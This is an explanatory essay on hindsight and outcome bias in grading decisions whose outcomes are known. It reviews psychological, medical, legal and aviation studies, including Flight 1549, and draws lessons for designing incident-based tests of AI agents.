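# Hindsight bias in grading AI decisions against cases whose outcomes are known

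## How much does knowing the outcome change human verdicts?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running code or searching records. Some tests of AI agents replay a past incident and score what the agent decides. The people who build such a test usually know how the incident ended, and this knowledge can make a reasonable choice look like a mistake, or a careless one look sound.

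Psychologists distinguish two biases that knowing an outcome can cause. In hindsight bias, people judge the outcome to have been more foreseeable than it was. In outcome bias, they rate the same decision, made on the same information, as better or worse because of how it turned out. Experiments have measured both biases in people, and the effects range from very large to none.

### How likely the ending seems

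*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the basic design. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know, such as the British campaign of 1814 against the Gurkhas of Nepal, along with four possible endings. One group was given nothing else. For each of four other groups, the passage ended with a sentence presenting a different one of the endings as true, so three of those groups were told a false ending. All the students then estimated the probability of each ending based on the passage, with the four estimates adding up to 100%.

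Students who weren't told the ending put the probability of a British victory at 33.8% on average, while students who had read that the British won put it at 57.2%. Students falsely told that the Gurkas had won put the probability of that outcome at 38.4%, compared with 21.3% among students told no ending. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events, and in every one, participants rated an outcome as more likely if they had been told it happened. The increase ranged from 3.6 to 23.4 percentage points, with a mean of 10.8. Only about 2% of those told an ending gave it a probability of 100%.

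The ending also changed which facts readers thought were important. One sentence in the passage said that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point scale of relevance, readers given no ending rated it 4.28, those who believed the British had won rated it 5.78, and those who believed the Gurkas had won rated it 4.11.

In a second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students the ending and asked them to answer as they would have if they had not known it. The reported ending still gained 9.2 points on average, not significantly less than the 10.8 in the first experiment. In a third, 94 students guessed how other students who did not know the ending had answered, and the gain was 8.7 points. But in the second experiment, two of the four reported endings for the Gurka campaign came out slightly below the no-ending baseline. Fischhoff attributed this to sampling error,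 which is plausible with 15 to 20 readers in most groups.

Later attempts to repeat the second experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a successful replication by Chen and colleagues (2021), with 890 participants and an effect of d = 0.60 (d is the gap between two groups in standard deviations). Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, fixed their analysis in advance, tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between judgments made with and without the ending. The pooled effect across all their comparisons was d = 0.12. FORRT also lists a second failed replication, Pinto (2024), but its reported result matches Seda's almost word for word, so the two may well use the same data. For neutral historical passages, the effect seems to be between small and moderate, and the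 10-point figure can't be assumed to hold in other settings.

The shift can look much larger when people judge whether somebody should have taken a precaution. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) asked mock decision-makers whether a city ought to pay for tenders over the winter to guard against a flood. Of those who judged beforehand, 24% said it should, while 56.9% of those who judged as jurors after a flood said it should have, according to Stetson University's *When A Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023). A special jury instruction written to counter hindsight did not help.

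### What grade the decision gets

A grader can mark a decision down because it ended badly, even without changing their estimate of how likely that outcome was. To isolate this effect, Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, stated the probabilities in the case. A 55-year-old man has a heart condition that stops him working. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. The operation succeeds in one version of the case, and the man dies in the other.

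Twenty undergraduates rated the quality of the thinking from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The physician's decision averaged 0.85 after the success and −0.05 after the death. The gap was much smaller when the patient made the same choice himself (1.00 and 0.75). Over all seven matched pairs, the mean gap was 0.70. Students gave both versions the same rating in 46% of comparisons, partly because each student saw both endings and many remembered their first answer. One pair, about a worthless test for a foot infection, showed no outcome effect (1.15 after the cure, 1.20 after the failure).

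Baron and Hershey's third experiment used a roulette wheel, which largely avoids a problem with medical vignettes, where readers may suspect the doctor of knowing more than they are told. A man turns down a sure $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, his choice scored 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. The gamble's outcome also affected the score when he took the sure $200 instead. That choice scored 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

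Their fifth experiment is perhaps the most troubling for anyone who grades by results. The participants, 111 students in Baron's course on thinking and decision making, read about a fellow student who bets for both of them on the colour of a card. The fellow student first draws from a deck of unknown composition, then switches to an ordinary deck. Switching after a loss makes sense, because a losing card is evidence that the unknown deck is a poor one. Switching after a win ignores evidence that the deck is a good one. So the student who switched after losing made the better decision. Yet after two losses, 12 participants became less willing to let the student choose for them and 3 became more willing, while after two wins, 13 became more willing and 1 less.

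Other effects were modest. In the fourth experiment, with 29 participants, the outcome changed decision ratings by 2.9 points on the 60-point scale and predictions of the physician's future competence by 3.4 points on a 100-point scale.

Baron and Hershey asked the last eight participants in their first experiment whether outcomes should count. Seven said they should not and one was unsure, but all seven still showed the bias. Four of the eight believed they had kept the outcome out of their ratings, but all four had rated the successes higher.

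*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger, preregistered replication with 692 online participants. Each saw only one version of the bypass case, so they had no earlier answer to copy. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after success and 0.45 after failure (d = 1.10), while the patient's scored 1.76 and 0.90 (d = 0.77). These are large effects, but they come from a single vignette. Most participants also said that the outcome *should* count. On a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes), the average in every condition was above 4, and only 44 people answered 1 or 2. Among those 44, ratings were still higher after success (d = 0.64, with a wide interval from 0.21 to 1.08). Participants answered this question after rating the decision, so some may have said yes to defend their ratings. Still, it is hard to say that most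 participants violated their own standard, though this doesn't settle whether the standard is mistaken.

Some of the disagreement may arise because "decision" has two meanings. In *Looking back on the London Olympics*, Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch (2015) point out that it can mean the process of deciding or the whole episode, including the outcome, as when a diner says that the fish was a good decision. When they asked people about the choice of London for the 2012 Games, three items on fairness, transparency and use of information grouped together statistically, but "overall, it was a good decision" did not group with them. A grader who takes "was this a good decision?" to include the outcome is answering a different question from the one a test designer probably meant.

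### Professional graders

Students' ratings of strangers' surgery are weak evidence of how professional graders judge. Van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?*, tested 62 supervisors of trainee general practitioners in Rotterdam, with an average of eight years' supervising experience. Each supervisor read six ambiguous cases, three with a good outcome and three with a bad one. Each case had two versions, which differed only at the end. In one case, a resident treats a breathless patient for pneumonia without considering a clot in the lung. The patient either recovers on antibiotics or deteriorates and is found to have a clot.

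Supervisors scored the resident from 1 to 10, where 6 is the lowest pass. The mean score was 6.26 after good outcomes and 5.25 after bad ones, so the average was a pass only when the outcome was good. Supervisors also wrote about 31% more negative feedback after a bad outcome, but the amount of praise stayed the same.

The bias may be hard to detect from a grader's written reasons. About 97% of the supervisors' feedback concerned the diagnostic process, regardless of how the case ended, so they hardly ever wrote that they were marking the result. When they scored the resident again after writing their feedback, their scores did not change significantly (P = .85), so this kind of reflection did not narrow the gap.

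The resident made an error in both versions by never testing for the alternative, so 5.25 could be the fair mark and 6.26 the lenient one. The supervisor experiment didn't include a group that saw no ending, so its results can't show which mark is fair.

For *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024) sent 191 Dutch doctors, mostly emergency physicians, four emergency cases in which the quality of care ranged from excellent to poor. Each doctor saw a given case with a bad outcome, a good outcome or no outcome.

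| Case and its preset quality of care | Doctors rating the care adequate, after a bad / no / good ending | Mean estimated chance of a bad ending, after a bad / no / good ending |
|---|---|---|
| Headache (excellent) | no significant difference | 8.0% / 6.6% / 7.4% |
| Abdominal pain (good) | 44% / 84% / 88% | 32.4% / 14.9% / 20.0% |
| Trauma (below average) | 9% / 31% / 43% | 43.5% / 32.1% / 31.5% |
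| Chest pain (poor) | 5% / 8% / 24% | 62.2% / 49.2% / 38.2% |

The middle figure in each cell is the useful one. In the abdominal case, the bad ending accounted for nearly all of the difference, halving the share of doctors who accepted decent care. In the chest-pain case, few doctors approved of the care to begin with, so a bad ending could not lower approval much. The good ending seems to have made doctors more willing to accept poor care, though this is tentative because the confidence intervals overlap a little. A test that keeps only disasters would therefore risk making graders too harsh on decent decisions, while one that keeps only near-misses that ended well would risk making them too lenient on poor ones.

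In the headache case, the outcome changed neither the ratings nor the estimated risk. Plaum and colleagues note that an earlier American study found the same pattern. They suggest that the bias may affect ratings of excellent care less, and also that every doctor knew the bad outcome was rare. One vignette is not enough to separate these explanations. Years of clinical experience made no detectable difference to the ratings.

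Fischhoff's students could not set aside a known outcome, but judges are legally required to do so in negligence cases, which depend on what the defendant could have foreseen at the time. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises a 2016 experiment by Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan, in which 84 German judges read a criminal case with or without the harm that followed. Judges who knew of the harm found it more foreseeable and affirmed negligence more often, and the rise in foreseeability statistically accounted for the rise in negligence findings. When the researchers asked instead whether *some* harm had been foreseeable, the two groups did not differ significantly. Oeberst and Goeckenjan suspect that the groups interpreted this vaguer question differently. The judges were young, with an average age of 31 and at most eight years of trial experience.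 Earlier findings on judges were sparse and mixed.

### Why the ending leaks into the verdict

In their review *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) divide the bias into three beliefs: "I said it would happen" (a distorted memory of one's own forecast), "it had to happen" (a feeling of inevitability), and "I knew it would happen" (a belief about one's own foresight). They tie each belief mainly to a different process.

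Distorted memory comes mainly from knowledge updating, in which new information joins what a person already knows and strengthens the parts that agree with it. In an experiment by Carli, people read about a romantic encounter, and some learned that it had ended in rape. A week later, these readers misremembered details of the evening in ways that fit the ending.

An outcome comes to feel inevitable through sense-making, the slower work of building a causal story that leads to it. A better story produces more bias. A surprising outcome can also produce more bias, but only if the reader finds an explanation that resolves the surprise. People believe they foresaw the outcome because of motives such as self-esteem and the wish for an orderly world, and because the finished story comes to mind easily.

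The evidence that these components are separate is limited. Roese and Vohs call it sparse and rely mainly on experiments by Nestler, Blank and Egloff (2010), who shifted one component without the others. Support for knowledge updating has grown since. Kreis, Hermann and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, set out to replicate a 2023 finding by Groß and colleagues. In that study, people's memory of their own estimates drifted towards the truth even when they had learned only the values of other objects in the same domain, and their estimates for new objects also improved. Simply replacing the old answer with the correct one would not produce this pattern, which looks more like a side effect of learning.

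Oeberst and Goeckenjan report that hindsight bias does not appear when people lack the mental resources for causal reasoning, which is strong evidence that sense-making contributes to the bias. If this finding is right, the bias comes from careful thought, and telling a grader to think harder could easily make it worse.

Someone who grades a finished case usually made no forecast beforehand, so there is no earlier estimate to misremember. The remaining concerns are that the outcome will seem more inevitable or foreseeable than it was, and that a good or bad result will sway the grade directly. How these effects combine is unsettled. *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias* (2023) reports ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 participants, in which a harmful ending raised the perceived probability of harm, and this in turn raised attributions of negligence and blame. The results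 for the German judges fit that pattern. Blank and colleagues did not find it when they surveyed 275 British and German respondents about the choice of London for the Olympics. The perceived success of the Games and the perceived foreseeability of a success separately predicted respondents' verdicts on the choice, and perceived success was the stronger predictor. The survey did not manipulate the outcome, so it is weaker evidence about causes. But Baron and Hershey's gambles also suggest a direct effect, since nobody had to estimate the odds of a roulette wheel. Giving graders the true probabilities would presumably prevent the outcome from changing their probability estimates, but not from influencing their grades directly.

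It is less clear how the direct route works. Baron and Hershey guessed that knowing the outcome draws attention to the arguments it seems to support, so that a death on the operating table makes the 8% risk of dying seem more important. To test this, they asked people to rate the importance of each argument. The ratings moved as predicted for physicians' surgical decisions, but not for patients' decisions or for decisions about tests, and Baron and Hershey could not explain the difference.

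### From vignettes to long records

Nearly all of this evidence comes from cases that fit on a page. The vignette's writer has already chosen the relevant facts and stated the outcome in a single conspicuous line, and the reader gives a verdict within minutes. Someone reviewing a real incident or an AI agent's log may have hundreds of entries and must decide which ones to read.

That difference could make the bias stronger or weaker. Fischhoff's readers changed their minds about which of a dozen facts mattered, even though they could see all of them. A reviewer who knows the outcome of a case can go further, searching the record for entries that point to that outcome and never opening the ones that point elsewhere. Vignette experiments can't measure this bias in what people choose to read. But a long record also contains far more evidence of how the decision-maker reasoned, which might weaken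 the influence of the outcome. Van Sassen and colleagues concede that their written cases leave out the interacting causes behind real diagnostic errors.

Studies of actual files would help most here. Banham-Hall and Stevens (2019), cited in Schachtman Law's *Hindsight Bias*, looked at clinicians who review case notes after the event and concluded that hindsight bias "critically impacts" their assessment of the quality of care. Their work suggests that the bias affects reviews of case notes as well as vignettes, but we can't estimate the size of the effect in case notes from the one-point gap among the Rotterdam supervisors.

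## When is an outcome fair evidence about a decision?

Researchers who study outcome bias count any effect of the outcome on the grade as an error, which is fair in their experiments because they try to show participants everything the decision-maker knew. Outside those experiments, graders often see much less, and Baron and Hershey accept that the outcome can then be a legitimate clue to what the decision-maker knew. They write that if a grader has no other information, it is reasonable to start by assuming that a disaster such as a space-shuttle accident resulted from a bad decision.

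### A grader who sees only the result

Suppose half of all decisions of some kind are sound, and sound ones fail 20% of the time while unsound ones fail 50% of the time. Out of 200 decisions, 20 of the 100 sound ones and 50 of the 100 unsound ones fail, so 20 of the 70 failures followed a sound decision. A grader who knows only that a decision failed should therefore lower their estimate of the chance that it was sound from 50% to about 29%. A grader who knows only that it succeeded should raise the estimate to about 62% (80 out of 130).

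A grader can use Bayes' rule to work out how likely it is that a failed decision was unsound. Suppose the odds that it was unsound start at 1 to 1, and that unsound decisions fail 50% of the time and sound ones 20%. The grader multiplies the starting odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the failure rate of unsound decisions divided by that of sound ones (50/20, or 2.5). The new odds are 2.5 to 1, or a probability of about 71%. If sound and unsound decisions failed equally often, the ratio would be 1 and the grader would learn nothing from the failure about whether the decision was sound.

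The starting odds matter too. If 90% of a team's decisions are sound, a failure still leaves a 78% chance that the decision behind it was sound.

Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, defended inferring the quality of a decision from its outcome when the decision-maker has, or ought to have, more information than the judge. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, objected that this is a probabilistic form of affirming the consequent. The fallacy is to argue that because bad decisions cause failures, a failure must have come from a bad decision. The objection applies to graders who ignore the prior odds that the decision was bad or forget that sound decisions also fail. If a grader accounts for both, the inference is valid, though often weaker than it feels.

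In *Finding Error* (2003), the legal scholar Chris Sanchirico sets two conditions for using an outcome to infer what someone else knew. That person must have been in a position to know more than the grader, and must now be unable or unwilling to reveal all of it. He illustrates the inference with two urns, one holding 75 red balls and 25 black, the other 25 red and 75 black. An experimenter picks an urn by coin toss, draws a ball, shows it to only one group and puts it back. A second group, which hasn't seen the ball, should put the chance that it was red at 50%.

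The experimenter then draws another ball in front of everybody, and it is red. The mostly red urn is now 75% likely, so the chance that the first group saw a red ball rises to 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25, or 62.5%. The second draw is evidence about what the first group knew, even though it could not have influenced their knowledge.

Sanchirico thinks this inference may have inflated some measurements of hindsight bias. In Kamin and Rachlinski's flood experiment, the city had built the drawbridge where debris collected and had operated it for several months, so jurors could reasonably suppose that the city knew more about the danger than they had read. Some of the gap between jurors and planners may therefore come from sound reasoning, and the experiment can't show how much. Sanchirico also warns that if jurors infer too little from an outcome when it is fair evidence, hindsight bias may partly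 offset that error, and removing the bias could make verdicts worse.

### A grader with the same file

The inference stops working once the grader has the decision-maker's information and can see the choice. Whether a choice was sound depends on those two things alone. Take every case with the same file and the same choice. Either all of these decisions were sound or none were, and the ones that failed are no different in quality from the ones that succeeded. In symbols:

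P(sound | file, choice, failure) = P(sound | file, choice)

As Sanchirico puts it, the outcome is a proxy for what the decision-maker knew, so it adds nothing once the grader can learn that another way.

Wittlin (2016), in *Hindsight Evidence*, describes a father who manages his children's money, takes half of it to a casino and bets it on black at roulette. His chance of losing is 52.6%. Whether the bet was prudent depends on whether a guardian should take that risk with that money, and the result of the spin has no bearing on that.

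The wheel's odds are known, but in most cases someone has to estimate the odds, and the outcome may be evidence that the estimate was wrong. Suppose a physician operates relying on a published death rate of 8%, and a grader thinks there is a 5% chance that the true rate is 40%. If the patient dies, Bayes' rule raises that 5% to about 21%, which is a reason to check the published rate. The death counts against the physician only if he had reason to doubt that rate at the time. Such doubts also seem too small to explain the large outcome effect that Aiyer and colleagues found with the same 8% figure.

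A grader can have the whole file and still be unsure what it supports. Brian Hedden's *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* describes an analyst with raw data on a chemical and a rare cancer who can't remember how to write one step of the calculation. One version of the step gives an exposed person a 0.999 probability of cancer, and the other gives 0.001. The analyst thinks the two versions are equally likely to be right, then learns that an exposed person did get the cancer. The first version is now almost certainly correct, so the original data supported a prediction of cancer much more strongly than the analyst could tell beforehand.

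One objection is that a perfectly rational grader would never have been unsure what the evidence supported. Hedden doubts this, because even a perfectly rational grader should allow that they might have made a mistake. He adds that even if the objection is right, real graders are not perfectly rational, and learning from the outcome is a sensible response to that. He concedes that people can revise their judgments too much, or for bad reasons such as protecting their self-esteem. Even so, he thinks hiding outcomes from jurors may be a mistake.

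Hedden's argument is a good one for graders who can't interpret the evidence or get help. If a grader can redo the calculation or ask someone who knows the method, either is a much better way to settle the doubt than looking up how one case ended.

The online discussion *only fools avoid hindsight bias* contains a related dispute. One side says that the hindsight shift follows from probability theory for anyone who updates on evidence and whose opinions tend to track the truth. A critic replies that graders who revise a forecast upward whenever the event happens will systematically overrate the forecaster. Both can be right, because estimating what the evidence supported is a different task from scoring the forecast somebody made.

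### One run and fifty runs

Many outcomes together are much better evidence about a decision than a single outcome. Suppose an AI agent can use either of two tools, one that succeeds 85% of the time and one that succeeds 60% of the time. If someone tries each tool once, there is only a 34% chance that the better tool succeeds and the worse one fails (0.85 × 0.40). There is a 9% chance that only the worse tool succeeds, and a 57% chance that both succeed or both fail. So about two-thirds of the time, trying each tool once either favors the worse tool or doesn't favor either.

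After ten runs of each, the worse tool still does at least as well as the better one about 15% of the time. After 50 runs of each, that falls to about 0.3%. These figures hold only if the runs are independent and the success rates stay fixed.

Even professionals read too much into single results. *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, a study of professional basketball coaches, found that they were more likely to change strategy after a loss than after a win, even when the loss was too narrow to be evidence of how good the team was. They did this even when they had expected to lose and when the cause of the loss was outside the team's control.

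A past incident shows how the choice people made turned out once, and nobody saw how the alternatives would have ended. An incident-based test puts an AI system into past cases and scores what it decides. Fifty incidents in such a test count as fifty trials of one choice only if the options and conditions were much the same each time. Fifty unrelated emergencies are closer to single trials of fifty different choices.

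### Outcomes as evidence in court

Judges and juries often have to decide whether someone acted reasonably before a harm they already know occurred. In an essay in the *Columbia Law Review*, Wittlin argues that American courts handle this haphazardly. Some treat the outcome as obviously relevant, others exclude it with a remark about 20/20 hindsight, and few explain why. She proposes that courts recognise outcomes as a category of evidence and apply the Bayesian test, under which an outcome is relevant if it is more likely on one side's account of the facts than on the other's.

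Her main example is *Sherrod v. Berry*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1988. A police officer stopped a car soon after a nearby robbery and shot the driver dead. He testified that he fired because the man had reached quickly into his coat as if for a weapon. The driver was unarmed. The jury heard this and awarded his father, the plaintiff, more than $1.6 million.

The appeals court ordered a new trial. The majority reasoned that the jury must not have more information than the officer had when he fired. This is an information cut-off, a rule that the grader sees only what was available at the moment of decision. Judge Cummings dissented, arguing that the absence of a weapon could help the jury work out how the driver had moved and whether to believe the officer's description.

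Wittlin sides with Cummings, and she seems right about the evidence. The majority's rule is a sensible standard for judging the officer, but applying it requires knowing what he saw, which was in dispute. She points out that courts have admitted the same kind of evidence for more than a century when civilians on trial for homicide claim they shot somebody who was drawing a weapon. She also accepts that other evidence, such as a video of the shooting, could reduce the value of this evidence so much that a judge should exclude it.

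*Hindsight Bias in Antitrust Law* (2018) defends the stricter view with the example of a police search. A judge deciding whether officers had good enough grounds to search somebody already knows that they found evidence of a crime, and the article argues that this discovery should not affect the ruling. Wittlin would allow an exception where an officer says that he smelled burnt marijuana before searching a car, because his story is more credible if the search turned up burnt marijuana than if it didn't. If nobody disputes what the officers perceived beforehand, the two positions lead to nearly the same result.

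Wittlin argues that outcomes can help a jury establish facts but can't help it choose the standard to apply to those facts. Suppose one treatment costs $1,000,000 and has a 25% chance of saving a patient's life, while another costs $50,000 and has a 15% chance. Whether the patient lives can't show which treatment struck the better balance between cost and benefit.

She also argues that the kind of failure can reveal more about a decision than its severity. A surgical team rarely leaves a sponge inside a patient without negligence, whereas a fatal heart attack after surgery can easily follow good care. The sponge does less harm but is much stronger evidence of a bad decision, so a grader who scales the penalty to the damage would wrongly penalize the heart attack more.

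In negligence cases, every plaintiff has suffered some injury, so injury alone can't distinguish one case from another. Wittlin thinks that it should still affect the starting odds, because drivers who collide while changing lanes are more often negligent than drivers who change lanes in general. Other scholars, including Richard Posner and Edward Cheng, hold that a fair trial should begin at even odds. Wittlin notes that the inference fails when somebody has already screened the cases. For instance, the patent office rejects inventions it considers obvious before any patent reaches trial. If a test designer picks incidents because the original decision looked defensible, the bad outcomes no longer indicate how many of the decisions were unsound.

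The main objection to admitting outcomes as evidence is that people give them too much weight. Wittlin takes this seriously but thinks the danger is limited. She cites a 1991 meta-analysis that estimated hindsight bias would change the decisions of at most 7% to 27% of people. In two mock trials of close cases, about a third of participants switched sides. In a lopsided case about an unlawful search, support for the plaintiff fell only from 92% to 83% when the police had found incriminating evidence. A study of 900 judges found them equally likely to approve a search whether or not they knew its result. Wittlin advises judges to exclude an outcome when the case is close, the outcome is weak evidence and the expected bias is strong.

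That advice applies to a well-documented incident-based test. The designer writes the case file, so the grader can read everything the tested system was given, along with its choice. The grader then learns little or nothing more about the decision from the outcome, but could still be biased by it. Even on Wittlin's fairly generous approach, the grader usually shouldn't see the outcome. The case for showing it is stronger when the log is incomplete, or when the grader has to rely on a system's own account of what it saw.

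### Blame is a separate question

Some philosophers hold that an outcome affects how much blame a person deserves, even when it is not evidence about the quality of the decision. For example, many people blame a careless driver who hits a child more than an equally careless driver who does not. Philosophers call this moral luck. Philopedia's *Outcome Bias* describes the corresponding legal debate over whether responsibility should depend only on the risk a person created or also on the harm that followed.

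Baron and Hershey give a practical reason for considering harm when judging someone. It is usually hard to establish what the person knew, and severe consequences are a clue to how negligent they were. Even when we do know, punishing worse consequences more heavily may set a clearer precedent for others. Baron and Hershey therefore asked participants about the quality of the thinking and avoided the word "responsible", which readers can take as a question about punishment. A test designer who wants to grade the decision should word the question just as carefully, since a grader asked how responsible an agent was for an outage may reasonably take the damage into account.

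## What did accident investigators learn about judging decisions after a disaster?

Most of what a test designer can learn about a past incident comes from an investigation report. The investigators knew how the case ended before they started, and some safety researchers argue that this knowledge affects which facts they select and how they describe people's choices.

Congress requires the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), for example, to determine the probable causes of transport accidents and recommend ways to prevent more of them. Its investigators study flight recorders, wreckage and training records, interview the crew and run simulations. They then write a report with the facts, an analysis, a probable cause and recommendations. US law bars the use of these reports as evidence in civil suits for damages. A test designer who turns one into an answer key (the choice or rubric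 that a test counts as correct) is therefore grading decisions with a document that was written to prevent accidents.

### Working backwards from the crash

Dekker (2002), in *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents*, describes three ways hindsight distorts investigations. His main example is an American Airlines flight that hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, after the crew accepted a late offer of a different runway.

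One distortion comes from picking out evidence that fits the outcome. The Colombian investigators concluded that the crew had been hurrying. They cited the captain's request to keep the speed up in the descent, and a four-second exchange more than ten minutes later in which the first officer said they would have to "scramble to get down". Dekker objects that such fragments come from over half an hour of work, and that the crew had specific reasons for each at the time. He argues that a few remarks chosen because they suggest hurry can't establish it, though he doesn't show that the crew weren't hurrying.

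Another distortion comes from writing about what people "could have" done. After a 1994 crash in Charlotte, North Carolina, investigators wrote that the aircraft could have overcome the windshear if the crew had held the nose at 15 degrees, set a particular thrust and retracted the landing gear on schedule. That may well be true, but it doesn't explain why the crew acted as they did. Dekker thinks a series of such statements makes continuous work look like a series of choices that people kept getting wrong, when many of these moments did not look like choices at the time. This is a problem for incident-based tests, because a designer who works back from the ending to find the decision point (the moment at which the tested system must choose) will tend to pick one of these apparent choices.

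Investigators also write about what people "should have" done, pointing to a rule they broke or a signal they missed. After the Cali crash, Boeing listed the indications that the aircraft was turning left, including about 16 degrees of bank and a curved path on the map display. In Dekker's terms, the list shows that these data were *available*, meaning physically present in the cockpit, but not that they were *observable* to people with several other tasks and goals competing for their attention.

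David Woods and Richard Cook, two other leading figures in this critique, argue in *Perspectives on Human Error* that the search for causes tends to stop at the people closest to the failure. Erik Hollnagel wants safety researchers to study how ordinary work goes right as well as how it goes wrong, which he calls moving from Safety-I to Safety-II. *State of science evolving perspectives on human error* treats his proposal and Dekker's as parts of one shift in the field. The proposals fit together because Dekker observes that people in accidents were often doing things that usually end well, so someone who reads only accident reports could easily mistake normal practice for recklessness.

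Dekker's alternative is the local rationality principle, which holds that people do what is reasonable given their limited knowledge, goals, attention and time. Investigators should therefore ask why an action made sense when the person took it. He proposes five steps:

1. Lay out the events in the language of the people doing the work, usually on a timeline.
2. Divide the timeline into episodes if it is long.
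3. Reconstruct what data were available in each episode.
4. Work out what people were trying to do, what they knew and what they were attending to.
5. Only then describe their behaviour in psychological terms.

Dekker says many investigations stop at the third step, so a test designer who copies facts from a report will often get the instrument readings without the competing demands. This is easier to fix for AI agents than for pilots in one respect, because a complete log records exactly what text an agent received, though not which parts affected its choice.

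### Flight 1549

On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 hit a flock of Canada geese at about 2,800 feet, about two minutes after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York, and lost almost all thrust in both engines. Three and a half minutes later, Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed the plane on the Hudson River. All 155 people on board survived, five of them with serious injuries.

Could he have reached a runway? For the NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), investigators took pilots to an Airbus simulator in Toulouse and had them try. They discarded five of the 20 runs because of poor data or malfunctions. The remaining 15 came out as follows:

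| Runway attempted | Runs | Successful landings after an immediate turn |
|---|---|---|
| LaGuardia, runway 22 | 6 | 2 |
| LaGuardia, runway 13 | 7 | 5 |
| Teterboro, runway 19 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 15 | 8 (53%) |

The investigators had told these pilots that the engines were about to fail and that their task was to turn for an airport. Sullenberger and his first officer had to work out what had happened. The first officer spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to restart the engines because he did not know how badly they were damaged. More than a minute after the strike, Sullenberger remarked that the left engine was "coming back up a little bit". When the investigators had a pilot wait 35 seconds before turning back to runway 13, to allow for the time needed to recognise the problem and choose a response, the attempt failed.

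One failed run is weak evidence, given that nearly half of the attempts failed anyway. Two studies using computer route planners give a better idea of how long the aircraft could still have reached LaGuardia. Paul, Hole and colleagues (2017), in *Flight Trajectory Planning for Fixed-Wing Aircraft in Loss of Thrust Emergencies*, counted time from when the captain said "birds", about a second before the bird strike, and tested the aircraft's recorded position every four seconds. Assuming the aircraft could glide 17.25 feet forward for each foot of height lost, the planner could still find a route to LaGuardia after 28 seconds but not after 32. With a glide ratio of 19 to 1, it could find one for up to 36 seconds.

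Atkins (2010), in *Emergency Landing Automation Aids*, finds roughly the same time limit as Paul and colleagues. Her figure of about 16 seconds is lower because she starts counting when the aircraft reached its greatest height, about 16 seconds after "birds" on the other timeline. The last position from which her planner found a runway has the same coordinates as the 28-second position used by Paul and colleagues.

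The studies disagree about which runway the plane could have reached. From that position, Atkins's planner could reach only runway 22, while the other planner, using a glide ratio of 17.25 to 1, could reach only runway 13. The studies assumed different heights, glide ratios and bank angles. An answer key that named the correct runway would depend on those assumptions.

Setting the cockpit recording beside the planner's results shows how little time the crew had:

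| Seconds after "birds" | What was happening | Could the planner used by Paul and colleagues still reach LaGuardia? |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | The captain takes control | Yes |
| 23 | The captain begins his distress call, saying they are turning back to LaGuardia | Yes |
| 32 | The controller first replies | Only at 19 to 1 |
| 40 | The first officer starts the engine-failure checklist | No |

At about 60 seconds, Captain Sullenberger declined runway 13 and said they might end up in the Hudson. The NTSB concluded that ditching gave the people on board the best chance of survival. In testimony quoted by Atkins, Sullenberger said that turning towards LaGuardia would have ruled out every other option and that he "couldn't afford to be wrong". A direct return would also have meant crossing Manhattan. Taken at face value, a 53% chance of reaching a runway means a 47% chance of coming down somewhere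 else, possibly in a crowded city, and a count of successful landings leaves out that risk.

News coverage soon used the simulator runs to judge the captain. MPR News' *A final look at Flight 1549* (2010) reported that tests showed he "could have made it back safely". It also reported Airbus's view that a return was technically feasible but that the pilots had made the right decision. Both can be true, because the judgment about feasibility rests on what investigators learned later, while the judgment about the pilots' decision rests on what they could have known at the time.

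A designer who replays an incident with an AI agent can easily put it in the position of the briefed pilots by starting the scenario at the moment that turned out to matter, describing the failure as a settled fact and letting the agent take as long as it likes. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), for example, tests AI agents on 73 emergency tasks in simulated cockpits of two light aircraft. An agent can read an instrument without changing the state of the aircraft, and the episode ends when the agent submits or runs out of turns. This is a reasonable way to test knowledge of emergency procedures, and because the tasks come from pilots' handbooks, the right answers don't depend on how any accident ended. But a replay of Flight 1549 under the same rules would remove the delay that made turning back too risky.

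The right decision could also depend on how quickly the agent can make it. Atkins's planner finds a route in under a second, so an automated system that recognised the failure immediately might have had good reason to turn back. A fair replay would delay the agent's action by as long as it really needs to decide, including the time to establish that the engines won't recover.

Luck also contributed to the good result at the river. The aircraft carried equipment for long flights over water that this flight did not require, and the first ferry arrived within about four minutes. Neither fact makes the captain's choice better. If the aircraft had broken up on the water, people would probably have found the eight successful simulator landings far more damning, even though the evidence for his decision would have been the same.

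### One case with three endings

Dekker supports his argument with examples, while *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias* (Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) shows reviewers changing their reading of a case when they learn its ending. The researchers ran focus groups with doctors in north-west England and north Wales, using a real case from a public database of investigations into homicides by patients. Every group first discussed the risks and how to manage them without knowing the outcome. Halfway through, the facilitators told each group one of three endings: the patient had died by suicide, had killed someone, or had been involved in no serious incident.

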